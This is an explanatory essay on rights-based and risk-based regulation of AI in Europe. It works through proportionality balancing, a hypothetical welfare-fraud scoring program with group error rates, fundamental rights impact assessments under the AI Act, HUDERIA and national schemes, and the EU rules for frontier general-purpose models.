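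He tests the formula on a German ruling that upheld the criminal ban on cannabis. The ban certainly limited people's liberty, so Rᵢ is 1. The court found the legislature's evidence that the ban was needed merely plausible, so Rⱼ is ½. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the denominator is 4 × ½ = 2, so the numerator cannot exceed 2 if the ban is to survive. The judges must therefore have regarded a criminal ban as no more than a moderate interference with liberty, although they did not say so. Someone who considers prosecution a serious interference can see which premise to dispute.

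The doubling scale makes the worst interferences disproportionately hard to justify. In Alexy's example of life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub, which uses a finer version with nine grades, liberty weighs 256 times as much as the reason for punishing. Subtracting grades numbered 1 to 9 would give a gap of only 8. He accounts for absolute rights by giving them an infinite abstract weight. A constitution's drafters can also do the balancing once and write down the result as a rule, as Germany's did with "The death penalty is abolished."

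Another objection is that proportionality lets unelected judges overrule parliaments as "judge-kings", a complaint that *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* traces to the German jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde. Alexy's main answer is that stalemates return the choice to the legislature. This is only partly reassuring, because judges also decide what counts as a stalemate. Moving one judgment from "moderate" to "serious" doubles the weight of that side and can reverse the result. Alexy accepts that the numbers merely stand for judgments, which need reasons of their own. The formula helps a reader find where two judges disagree, but it cannot settle the disagreement.

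### Weighing risks

To apply the simple formula of probability times severity to several possible harms, a risk assessor adds up the products. Gasiola and colleagues call the total expected risk:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Suppose a region has 100,000 benefit claimants, and its fraud program wrongly flags 4,000 of them a year. Each claimant has a 4 percent chance of losing her payments for a few weeks, which the assessor rates at 10 on a severity scale, and a 0.1 percent chance of being evicted as a result, rated at 200. Her expected risk is 0.04 × 10 + 0.001 × 200 = 0.6.

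The assessor then looks for controls. If caseworkers check every flag before the region stops any payments, they might halve both probabilities and lower the figure to 0.3. If nobody can make the flags more accurate, the region can use a compensating control, a measure that makes up for a danger the region cannot remove. Emergency payments within two days might reduce the severity of a suspension from 10 to 4 and prevent the evictions, leaving a risk of 0.04 × 4 = 0.16. The assessor compares this residual risk with the level the law or the organisation accepts. Article 9 of the AI Act does not set that level.

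The emergency payments cut the expected risk by almost three quarters, yet the program still treats 4,000 innocent people as suspects. A court would count the payments in the region's favour as a safeguard, but would still ask the region to justify suspecting the individual claimant.

Choosing the severity scores is the hardest part. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission concluded that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. Courts sometimes do so after a violation, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his data abroad. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity without pricing them, which is closer to what judges do. But a rank can't be meaningfully multiplied by a probability, so an assessor who wants to calculate expected risk needs at least a rough numerical scale. Alexy's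 numbers have the same weakness, and he describes his fraction as only an analogy.

### The welfare program, calculated both ways

The 4 percent average hides a great deal if one ethnic minority makes up 10,000 of the claimants and suffers most of the errors:

| | Claimants | Wrongly flagged | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 10,000 | 2,400 | 24% |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 1,600 | about 1.8% |
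| All claimants | 100,000 | 4,000 | 4% |

An assessor who looked only at the average and accepted error rates up to 5 percent would approve the program. If engineers then reduced the error rate for everyone else to 1 percent and left the minority's unchanged, the average would fall to 3.3 percent, and she might record progress. But members of the minority would then be 24 times as likely as other claimants to be wrongly flagged, up from about 13 times.

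A claimant from the minority would start with the first two rows. The EU's Race Equality Directive covers social security. Under it, an apparently neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the authority shows that the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A thirteenfold difference would almost certainly require the region to justify the practice. In *D.H.*, the Strasbourg court relied on similar statistics, which showed that Roma children in the Czech city of Ostrava were 27 times as likely as other children to be placed in special schools for pupils with learning difficulties.

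Suppose the region's engineers then discover that much of the gap comes from one input, changes of address, because people in the minority move more often. Without this input, the program wrongly flags 900 minority claimants (9 percent) and 3,600 others (4 percent). An assessor who minimises expected risk would keep the original program, since every wrongful flag has the same severity and the new version raises the total from 4,000 to 4,500.

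The region could use the same figures in court to argue that the new version makes more mistakes, so it is not a milder measure that works equally well. If the judge agrees, the program passes the necessity step and the balance decides the case. She might rate the disadvantage to the minority as serious (4) and the harm from the 500 extra errors as moderate (2), with equal abstract weights and reliable evidence for both. The result is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the claimant wins. If she rates the extra errors as serious too, the result is 1 and the region may keep its program. The minority can therefore lose under rights law, but the region has to justify its choice to the people it disadvantages.

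A careful risk assessor would calculate the risk separately for each group instead of using the average, and might set a maximum that no group may exceed. At 24 percent, the program would fail almost any such limit. The AI Act pushes providers of high-risk systems toward this approach by requiring them to examine their data for bias and document the system's accuracy for the groups it will be used on. Averaging is therefore a flaw in some risk assessments, and risk regulation does not require it.

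An assessor who compares harm between groups has to know which groups to compare, and she will usually take the list from discrimination law. Harm can also fall on people with a combination of characteristics, such as older minority women, and there may be too few of them for reliable figures. The comparison also does not tell her how large a gap is acceptable. European discrimination law sets no fixed percentage either, but it requires the authority to justify the gap.

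### Two attempts to combine the methods

Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, build proportionality into the risk assessment. They propose "definitional balancing", in which an assessor resolves a conflict between rights by stating a rule that also applies to later cases. They combine this with "defeasible reasoning", in which a conclusion holds until new information overturns it. For instance, privacy takes priority over police facial recognition by default. A proven gain in public safety can override that default if there is no less intrusive alternative and safeguards such as bias audits are in place. Later evidence that the system is biased can overturn this justification, and the police then have to adjust the system or stop using it.

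For the welfare program, the rule might be that an authority may score claimants if no less intrusive check works as well and the scoring errors do not fall mainly on one group. The program might pass this test at launch but lose its justification if the authority later finds that the errors fall mainly on a minority. Being able to reapply the test suits AI systems, whose faults often appear only in use.

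In their method, the assessor describes each situation in which people might use the system, lists the rights that gain or lose there, and ranks them. For example, developers might train an AI system on patients' records without consent during a lethal pandemic. The assessor ranks privacy above public health but, because the system already sets privacy back, adopts public health as the right to pursue. The score adds points for each right adopted and deducts points for each right set back. With two ranked rights, the higher is worth 2 ÷ 1 = 2 points and the lower 2 ÷ 2 = 1, so the pandemic system scores 1 − 2 = −1. A designer reduces legal risk by choosing the set of uses with the highest total.

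The scoring has some of the same problems as averaging. With four ranked rights, the top one is worth 4 points and the others 2, about 1.3 and 1. A system that sacrifices the most important right but advances the other three therefore gets a positive score of about 0.3. Ferrigno and colleagues present their score as a heuristic and leave a full formal model to later work. They also assume that rights are not absolute, so the ban on torture and the essence of a right would need separate treatment.

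Gasiola and colleagues start from the AI Act and argue that quantified risk and fundamental rights are compatible if lawmakers and assessors balance in two steps. Lawmakers and assessors first weigh the possible harm to people's rights against the system's purpose, which gives the risk before any regulation. They then weigh how far regulation would reduce that risk against the burden on providers, deployers and regulators, and choose the lowest tier that leaves an acceptable risk. This explains why the Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons, which justify a similar intrusion.

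They reject expected risk as the sole measure because it would make an extreme harm with a tiny probability look mild. They read the Act as "severity-first", meaning that an assessor considers how bad the harm is before considering its probability. In the welfare example, losing subsistence income and suffering discrimination would both count as severe, and a low average error rate could not by itself make them negligible. They hold that damage to the core of a right outweighs any purpose, but add that a very low probability might move such a system from the prohibited tier to the high-risk one. In cases like *Saadi*, the Strasbourg court also considers how probable the violation is, but once it finds a real risk, it does not let the state proceed under supervision.

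The two-step framework convincingly describes how lawmakers wrote the tiers, but it is less reassuring about companies. Gasiola and colleagues themselves warn that a provider that chooses its own method can engage in "risk hacking", for example by choosing a convenient event to measure. If the welfare program scores all 100,000 claimants every week, it produces 5.2 million scores a year. Its 4,000 errors are then less than 0.08 percent of scores, although 4 percent of claimants are still wrongly flagged. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimates under several definitions, which would make risk hacking easier to spot.

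### Using sensitive data to find bias

Filling in the table requires knowing which claimants belong to the minority. Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids organisations to use "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. The right to data protection therefore conflicts with the right to equal treatment. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, Van Bekkum (2024) examines this conflict under the AI Act's original rule, which let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias.

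The Omnibus replaced that rule with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The city can therefore test the welfare program itself. The use of the data must be strictly necessary, and the bias must be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The organisation must also:

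- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- restrict reuse of the data, secure it and control who sees it;
- not pass it to anyone else;
- delete it once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
- record why it needed the data.

The EU's data-protection authorities supported a wider exception in principle. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they accepted that undetected bias may endanger more people than the test itself does. But they wanted to keep the stricter standard, whereas the Commission had proposed to require only that the use be "necessary". According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and the Parliament both restored the stricter standard. The authorities also asked lawmakers to limit the exception for lower-risk systems to cases where the possible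 effects of bias are "sufficiently serious". The final text is somewhat looser, requiring only that those effects be likely.

Strict necessity limits how much sensitive data the region can use. The region does not need to know the ethnic origin of all 100,000 claimants, because a random sample of 5,000 would include about 500 members of the minority. That is enough to estimate their error rate to within about four percentage points, which would easily reveal a gap between 24 percent and 1.8 percent. The same test would be less precise for smaller groups, so protecting them from discrimination can require more sensitive data for each member.

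The other conditions also have drawbacks. Because nobody may pass the data on, an outside auditor would probably have to run the test on the region's own systems. The region must also delete the data after correcting the bias, so if the bias returns when the company updates the program, the region would have to collect the data again. These drawbacks are worth accepting to keep a list of people's ethnic origins from spreading, especially in a welfare office that investigates fraud.

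Article 4a permits the newly included organisations to test for bias but does not require it, so a city can choose not to measure its error rates by group. Discrimination law already binds the city whether or not it measures them, and providers of high-risk systems will have a duty to look for bias once the Act's requirements apply to them. Article 4a fits both foundations. It fits the rights-based one because lawmakers weighed two rights against each other in advance and wrote down the result, as in definitional balancing. It fits the risk-based one because its safeguards are the kind of controls a risk manager would choose.

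### Does proportionality trade rights away too?

Campaigners object that an "acceptable" risk trades rights away, but defenders of risk regulation can reply that courts trade them away too. A city that passes all four steps of the proportionality test may lawfully interfere with the privacy of thousands of people. Alexy's formula also resembles a risk calculation, because it multiplies the seriousness of an interference by the reliability of the evidence, rather as one multiplies severity by probability. This could lend some support to Mei and Sag's view that rights language is a way of legitimising risk management.

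Some rights lawyers make the same charge against proportionality. Stavros Tsakyrakis argues that it only appears to avoid moral reasoning, and Alexy answers that nobody can rate an insult as serious without a moral argument about dignity. Ralf Poscher suggests that courts could instead guarantee a minimum level of each right. Alexy objects that this would let a state interfere seriously for a trivial reason, as long as it preserved the minimum.

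The reply shows that rights are sometimes traded off, but the two methods still differ in whose loss counts. A court weighs the interference with the claimant's right against the reason for it, while an expected-risk calculation adds her loss to everyone else's. Adding up losses sometimes protects people better, as it might have done with the many small effects that the court in *Bridges* declined to add up. The court's approach works better for people who lose heavily even though the total is favourable, such as the 2,400 wrongly flagged members of the minority.

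The two methods can also treat missing evidence differently. Under Alexy's second law of balancing, the more serious an interference is, the more certain its factual basis must be. If the region has only a plausible case that its program reduces fraud, its side of the fraction loses half its weight. Missing evidence also counted against the Dutch government in the SyRI case. A company that assesses its own system may instead benefit from missing evidence, because it can assign zero probability to a harm that nobody has recorded. Gasiola and colleagues point out that an assessor can guard against this by using the upper end of the plausible range. If a regulator required that, providers would have a reason to collect evidence rather than avoid it.

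## What do rights-impact assessments achieve in practice?

A rights-impact assessment is a structured study, made before or during an AI system's use, of how the system affects people's rights. Drawing on human-rights law, the assessor asks whose privacy or equal treatment the system could harm, then uses methods from risk regulation to estimate how severe and how likely the harm is. The main weakness is that the assessor usually works for the organisation that wants the system. Assessments have helped officials notice problems in their own projects, but the clearest cases of a project stopping followed a live test, an outside audit or a regulator's intervention.

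### Article 27 of the AI Act

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, such as a housing company or a private hospital, to assess how high-risk AI systems on the Annex III list affect people's rights, except systems for critical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). The same duty applies to banks that use AI to score people's creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life or health cover. Other private deployers have no such duty. A city that ranks job applicants with AI must therefore do an assessment, while a supermarket chain using the same software need not, though it may reject far more people.

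Before first using its welfare program, the city would have to describe:

- the process in which it will use the program;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the kinds of people and groups it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, given what the software company has disclosed;
- how staff will oversee the program;
- what the city will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

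The list resembles an ordinary risk assessment. It doesn't cover whether the city needs the program or whether a milder check would work as well, both of which a court applying the proportionality test would consider.

The city may reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case, including one by the software company, and must update its answers when circumstances change. It sends the completed form to the market surveillance authority but does not have to wait for a reply, because the authority does not approve assessments. Most public authorities must also put a summary in the EU's public database, though police and migration authorities use a section closed to the public. Banks and insurers do not have to publish anything. Article 27 is not on the list of duties that carry the €15 million maximum fine, so the penalty for skipping an assessment depends on national law.

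The Omnibus reduced the paperwork. Under the original text, the rights assessment had to "complement" the data-protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires. The version that the European Union published in July 2026 lets a deployer refer to the relevant parts of the data-protection assessment or copy them in. *AI Omnibus*, by the European civil-society law organisation ECNL, reports that some companies had wanted to abolish the rights assessment, and that negotiators could in effect have replaced it with the data-protection one. ECNL welcomed the outcome and had itself recommended cross-references. But organisations rarely publish data-protection assessments, so a summary that refers to one gives outsiders, such as welfare claimants, very little information.

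The official form for the fundamental rights impact assessment is still a draft. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, published it on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The office is also looking for deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the form is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online version will follow. The duty to carry out the assessment applies from 2 December 2027.

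Organisations need help with rights-impact assessments because few have done anything like them before. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, note that earlier assessments covered one right or a group of related ones, such as data protection or disability, whereas Article 27 appears to require organisations to assess all rights. They link the rights mentioned in the Act's recitals to 23 articles of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and expect the uncertainty to be a heavy burden for public bodies.

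Others have filled the gap with their own methods. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that Catalonia's data-protection authority released free software in October that rates four risk indicators for each right. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, wrote a guide for researchers with EU funding, which is not official EU guidance. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the guide uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights. Without the ban on averaging, the city could offset a severe risk of ethnic discrimination with good marks for data security.

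### HUDERIA

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's suggested method for the risk assessments that Article 16 of the AI Convention requires. The Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes it as non-binding guidance that governments and companies can use in whole or in part. HUDERIA grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and has four elements.

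In the context analysis, the team describes the system and the people it may affect. It then looks for conditions that make harm more likely, considering the field where the system will be used, how developers built it, and how staff will use it. In the welfare program, these conditions might be a history of discrimination in benefit checks, old address records, and caseworkers with no time to question a score. The team lists the rights at stake and decides how much further assessment the system needs. If the system is unlikely to affect rights, the assessment can end there.

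At this point, a team using HUDERIA also considers whether anyone should build or use the system at all. The "zero questions" include whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to control the risks. The team weighs benefits against risks, and separately considers whether the use is incompatible with human rights. The first step belongs to risk regulation and the second to human-rights law. Benefits cannot justify an incompatible use. Article 27 includes neither step.

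**Stakeholder engagement.** The team identifies the people who face the greatest risk, are most vulnerable to harm or have the least say in the design, and chooses a way to consult them. It also reflects on how its members' backgrounds might limit what they notice. A team of permanent residents with steady salaries might not think to consult claimants who move house three times a year. However, HUDERIA lets the organisation decide whether to consult anyone.

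In the risk and impact assessment, the team considers each possible harm to each affected group using four variables. HUDERIA treats the first three together as severity.

| Variable | What the team considers | The city's welfare program |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is | Some weeks without income, which is worst for people with no savings |
| Scope | How many people it reaches, and for how long | 700 people a year, perhaps concentrated in one group |
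| Reversibility | Whether people can return to their earlier situation | Back payments replace the money but not a lost home |
| Probability | How likely the harm is | 1.75 percent a year on average, possibly far more for some groups |

HUDERIA does not specify how to combine the variables. A team may use numbers, a grid or plain judgment, but HUDERIA suggests considering both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. This gives some protection to a small minority whose losses an average would hide.

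In the mitigation plan, the team tries first to avoid each harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people's situation, and only then to compensate them. The city could avoid some harm by continuing payments until a caseworker has checked the flag, and reduce it by removing unreliable data. It could restore people's situation with quick back payments, and compensate those who had lost their homes. The team repeats the assessment as the system or its surroundings change.

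HUDERIA's flexibility makes it usable in countries with very different laws, but also lets two teams follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same program. When the Council of Europe published HUDERIA in April 2026, it had yet to release the detailed questions for consulting people and the guidance on who is responsible for what.

### Dutch, Canadian and Scottish assessments

Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations in 2021. The ministry's *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022) divides the work into four parts: why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and model it will use, how staff will use the results, and what happens to fundamental rights. A legal adviser, the project leader and an expert in the field take part throughout. Interest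 groups and citizen panels have a role in only one part.

Of the schemes compared here, FRAIA comes closest to what a judge does. In its last part, the assessment team names the right at stake, rates how seriously the algorithm interferes with it, and considers whether the algorithm is suitable and necessary for its aim and whether that aim outweighs the interference. In 2022, the lower house of the Dutch parliament asked the government to make such assessments compulsory, but no general law requires FRAIA.

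Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a scored questionnaire. Since 2020 a Treasury Board directive has required federal departments to complete it before they launch a system that makes or supports decisions about people. The answers produce a risk score as a percentage of the maximum, and each quarter of the scale is an impact level:

- Level I (up to 25 percent) means little or no impact, which is brief and easy to reverse.
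- Level II (26 to 50 percent) means a moderate impact that people can probably reverse.
- Level III (51 to 75 percent) means a high impact that is hard to reverse.
- Level IV (over 75 percent) means a very high and irreversible impact.

The level determines the safeguards. At Levels I and II, the system may decide without a human, while at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. The department's most senior official must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV one. Departments must publish the results.

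Precautions such as consultation and data checks earn separate points. If a department earns at least 80 percent of these points, the directive takes 15 percent off its risk score. A program at 55 percent would drop from Level III to Level II, and the department could let it decide alone. This rewards careful work, but people whose cases the program decides could lose a human decision-maker because the department prepared well. A single score also allows the averaging that Mantelero's method rules out.

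In Scotland, the 2024 Act that incorporated the UN children's convention requires ministers to publish an assessment of how each government bill, and most regulations, would affect children's rights and wellbeing. They must do the same for strategic decisions about children where they think it appropriate. The duty covers laws and policies, not AI systems, so a council that buys software to rank requests for school places does not need an assessment. If ministers made national regulations on such software, they would have to publish one, and members of the Scottish Parliament could use it in the debate.

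| Scheme | Who assesses | Compulsory? | What the public sees | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, some banks and insurers | From 2 December 2027 | A summary from most public authorities | Only the deployer |
| HUDERIA | Any government or company | No | Whatever the user publishes | Only the user |
| Dutch FRAIA | Government bodies | No general legal duty | Whatever the body publishes | Only the body itself |
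| Canadian assessment | Federal departments | Yes, by government directive | The results | A senior official at Level III, ministers at Level IV |
| Scottish assessment | Ministers | Yes, by statute | The assessment | Parliament, by voting down the proposal |

### Do organisations carry them out?

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied how organisations assessed high-risk AI before the Act's duties began. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, held between summer 2024 and early 2025. The systems concerned asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. None of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection, technical faults, and legal or business risks, and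 some also tested for bias.

In FRA's interviews, nobody discussing education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. People describing the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. Many relied on human oversight as their main safeguard, although FRA warns that staff tend to trust a machine's output too readily. FRA found more awareness of discrimination than in its 2020 study, but not necessarily better assessments. The study is too small to estimate how common good practice is, and the interviewees were not yet required to carry out assessments. It does show that the Act will require most of them to do something new.

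In the Dutch pilots, public bodies applied the assessment to 15 algorithms between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA in action* (2024). The algorithms ranged from simple rules to machine learning, and some were only planned while others were in development or already in use. Facilitators from Utrecht University and a government technology team guided each organisation. The government's pilot report (2024) found that the exercise often left a good impression on people who had been sceptical, and that they valued the discussion between legal, ethical and technical staff. PONT Data&Privacy's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten* reports that participants sometimes found the process slow and some of the questions less relevant.

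These findings come from participants who had expert help, and there was no comparison group. The funding note to *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025) shows that the ministry that commissioned the tool also paid for the pilots, and that the university that designed it ran many of them. The pilots are decent evidence that officials learn from the conversation, but weaker evidence that claimants or patients end up better off.

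Audits suggest that organisations often skip assessments when nobody checks. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on 433 AI systems at 70 central-government organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using, and had entered only 5 percent of the 433 in the public register of algorithms. In 2022 the auditors had examined the quality of nine algorithms more closely, and six failed to meet the auditors' basic requirements. By comparison, the trainers for a workshop in *Introducing FRAIA*, a programme from the data-protection conference CPDP, had facilitated a little over 20 assessments in more than three and a half years.

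Canada requires federal bodies to publish impact assessments for automated tools that make decisions about people, but the public record has gaps. In April 2024 researchers at Western University published a register of about 300 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tested, while the government had published 18 assessments. Many of the tools did not need an assessment because they made no decisions about people, so 18 out of 300 is not a compliance rate. But an outsider could not tell which departments had a good reason for not publishing and which had not done the work.

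### Can an assessment stop a project?

Two Dutch cities abandoned programs much like the hypothetical one. Rotterdam used machine learning to choose welfare recipients for investigation, and suspended the system in 2021 after the city's audit office criticised it. Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a tool that flagged applications for closer examination. Its team tested the model for bias, found that it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often, and reweighted the training data. The city also consulted a council of welfare clients, which opposed the tool, but went ahead with a live pilot in 2023. In the pilot, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, and it did not outperform caseworkers. Amsterdam dropped it that November.

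Amsterdam's case is the best evidence that careful self-assessment can end a project. The city set out to measure fairness and accepted the result. But it overrode the clients' objections and dropped the project only when the figures were bad. Those objections were partly about whether the city should treat applicants as suspects at all, which measuring error rates could not settle.

FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise. Under Article 27, the market surveillance authority receives the form but has no duty to study it before launch. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an organisation whose data-protection assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce must consult the data-protection authority before going ahead, and the authority can forbid the use. The city's program might fall under both laws, so an unfavourable data-protection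 assessment could lead to a refusal that Article 27 does not provide for. However, the organisation decides whether the remaining risk is high, and Swiss officials found that companies in Switzerland very rarely consult.

When authorities look at an assessment, they can act on its defects. In 2019 a school in Skellefteå, Sweden, used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The national data-protection authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor, partly because its assessment was inadequate and it had not consulted the authority. In 2021 North Ayrshire Council in Scotland introduced facial recognition for lunch payments in nine schools, and paused it after the UK regulator made inquiries. The regulator concluded in 2023 that the council had probably broken data-protection law and that its assessment was also inadequate. Both authorities stepped in after children had used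 the systems.

The European Parliament wanted a stronger Article 27. Its 2023 text would have covered nearly all deployers of high-risk systems and required them to seek the views of affected groups and equality bodies. A deployer that could not find a way to mitigate the risks would have had to refrain from using the system and inform the authority. Governments did not accept this in the final negotiations. The stronger text would still have relied on the deployer to admit that its plan was inadequate, but if the deployer did not, an employee or journalist could have pointed to a clear rule.

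Another difficulty is that Article 27 requires the assessment before first use, and by then the city may have signed a contract and trained its staff. Lewis and colleagues note that the role of the assessment in public purchasing is still undefined. If the city assessed the program before inviting bids, it could require the supplier to leave out country of birth or to share error rates by group. After signing, it might have to pay for those changes. The Act does not stop a public body from assessing earlier and more broadly, or from deciding not to buy. A city could start now with *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, a five-phase guide by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights aimed mainly at public authorities.

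### Can a court review a poor assessment?

Courts have already reviewed assessments under older laws. In *Bridges*, the South Wales facial-recognition case, the High Court accepted the police's data-protection assessment, but the Court of Appeal found it deficient. The appeal judges based their finding on the police's mistake about Article 8 of the ECHR and did not recalculate the risks. Legal errors of this kind are much easier to prove in court than doubtful risk estimates.

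Environmental cases show how far courts can go in reviewing impact assessments. In *Finch* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that Surrey County Council had unlawfully allowed oil production at Horse Hill, because the environmental assessment had left out the emissions from burning the oil. The council could still have approved the wells after a complete assessment. In *Altrip* (2013), the Court of Justice of the EU held that people can challenge a permit over a defective assessment as well as a missing one, though a national court may reject the claim if the defect clearly made no difference to the decision.

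Article 27 of the AI Act gives claimants fewer legal options than environmental law does. Environmental claimants can challenge the permit, but the AI Act requires no permit for the city's program and gives the people affected no right to sue over the assessment. A claimant would have to argue under national administrative law that the city launched the program without proper preparation, or use the poor assessment to support a claim based on her own rights. The second approach is more promising. A city that had never compared the program's errors across ethnic groups would struggle to show that the program was necessary and proportionate. If the city had found a large gap and launched anyway, the assessment would be some of her best evidence, provided she could obtain it.

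Bank customers are in a weaker position because administrative courts do not normally review a private bank's internal decisions. A customer could complain to the market surveillance authority or rely on data-protection and discrimination law. The authority will have the bank's assessment, but the customer has no general right under the Act to see it.

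## Do rights-based duties fit frontier AI?

Rights-based duties only partly fit frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. Human-rights courts already require governments to regulate dangerous private activities to prevent deaths, and that duty could well extend to AI. But someone who sued their government today for failing to regulate a frontier developer would probably lose. The detailed rules for these models in Europe and the United States are risk-based, and they give the people at risk almost no rights they can enforce.

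### What makes frontier models different

The city's welfare program does one job, and the city can name the people it affects. A frontier model has no fixed purpose. One customer uses it to translate a letter, another to find a flaw in a hospital's software, and a third might try to grow a dangerous virus with its help. Such a model is hard to classify under a list of high-risk uses such as Annex III. Courts have trouble too, because a case normally starts with one person and something that has happened to her.

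The worst harms are also uncertain, and they would fall on whole populations. Suppose a new model raises the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic that kills a million people by one in 10,000. That adds 100 expected deaths a year. But nobody has observed such an epidemic, so one expert may put the increase at one in a million and another at one in a hundred. The expected toll could be anything from 1 to 10,000 deaths a year, a range that gives a regulator little help in deciding. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for British MPs, records continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

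The ECHR binds only states, but the developers of frontier AI are private companies, and often foreign ones. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), firms based in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models, outside the UK's jurisdiction.

Rights law works better against the ordinary harms of these models, because some of it applies regardless of a model's purpose. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI, an American company, to stop processing Italian users' data. Within days OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding age checks, clearer privacy information and ways to object to data processing. But data-protection law does little for the victims of a weapon that a stranger designs with a model's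 help.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Most providers have to document their models, inform the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps). The provider of such a model must tell the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

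The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude measure of danger, but the developer knows it before anyone uses the model, so the law does not have to predict its uses. Once a model is covered, its provider must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

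The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The effects that count include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so the definition gives fundamental rights the same standing as public health.

The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can fine a provider and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. The rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and a panel of scientists can alert the AI Office to a danger, but a resident who fears the model has no comparable right.

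The chapter is weaker on models that never leave the laboratory. The Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. One of its recitals also treats a model as not on the market if the company uses it purely internally, it is not essential to a product or service, and it does not affect people's rights. Whether the risk rules apply therefore depends partly on a test based on rights. That test is unreliable in the case that worries safety researchers most, a company using an unreleased model to build its successor. Until something goes wrong, the company can plausibly argue that this affects nobody's rights.

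### How the Code of Practice ranks rights

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Code's protection of fundamental rights weakened as the experts redrafted it. The first draft, of November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic. In the third draft, of March 2025, the experts moved discrimination to a separate list of risks that companies only had to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that lawmakers had never meant assessing such risks to be optional.

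The final text is a compromise. Signatories must always assess four specified risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also use a structured process to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The text's examples include non-discrimination, privacy and non-consensual intimate images. A company must treat a risk found this way as fully as the specified four only if it concludes that the risk is systemic. It must therefore ask whether its model could discriminate on a large scale, but it may answer no and stop there, which it can't do with biological weapons.

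The deadlines for reporting serious incidents follow a similar order. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and fifteen for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

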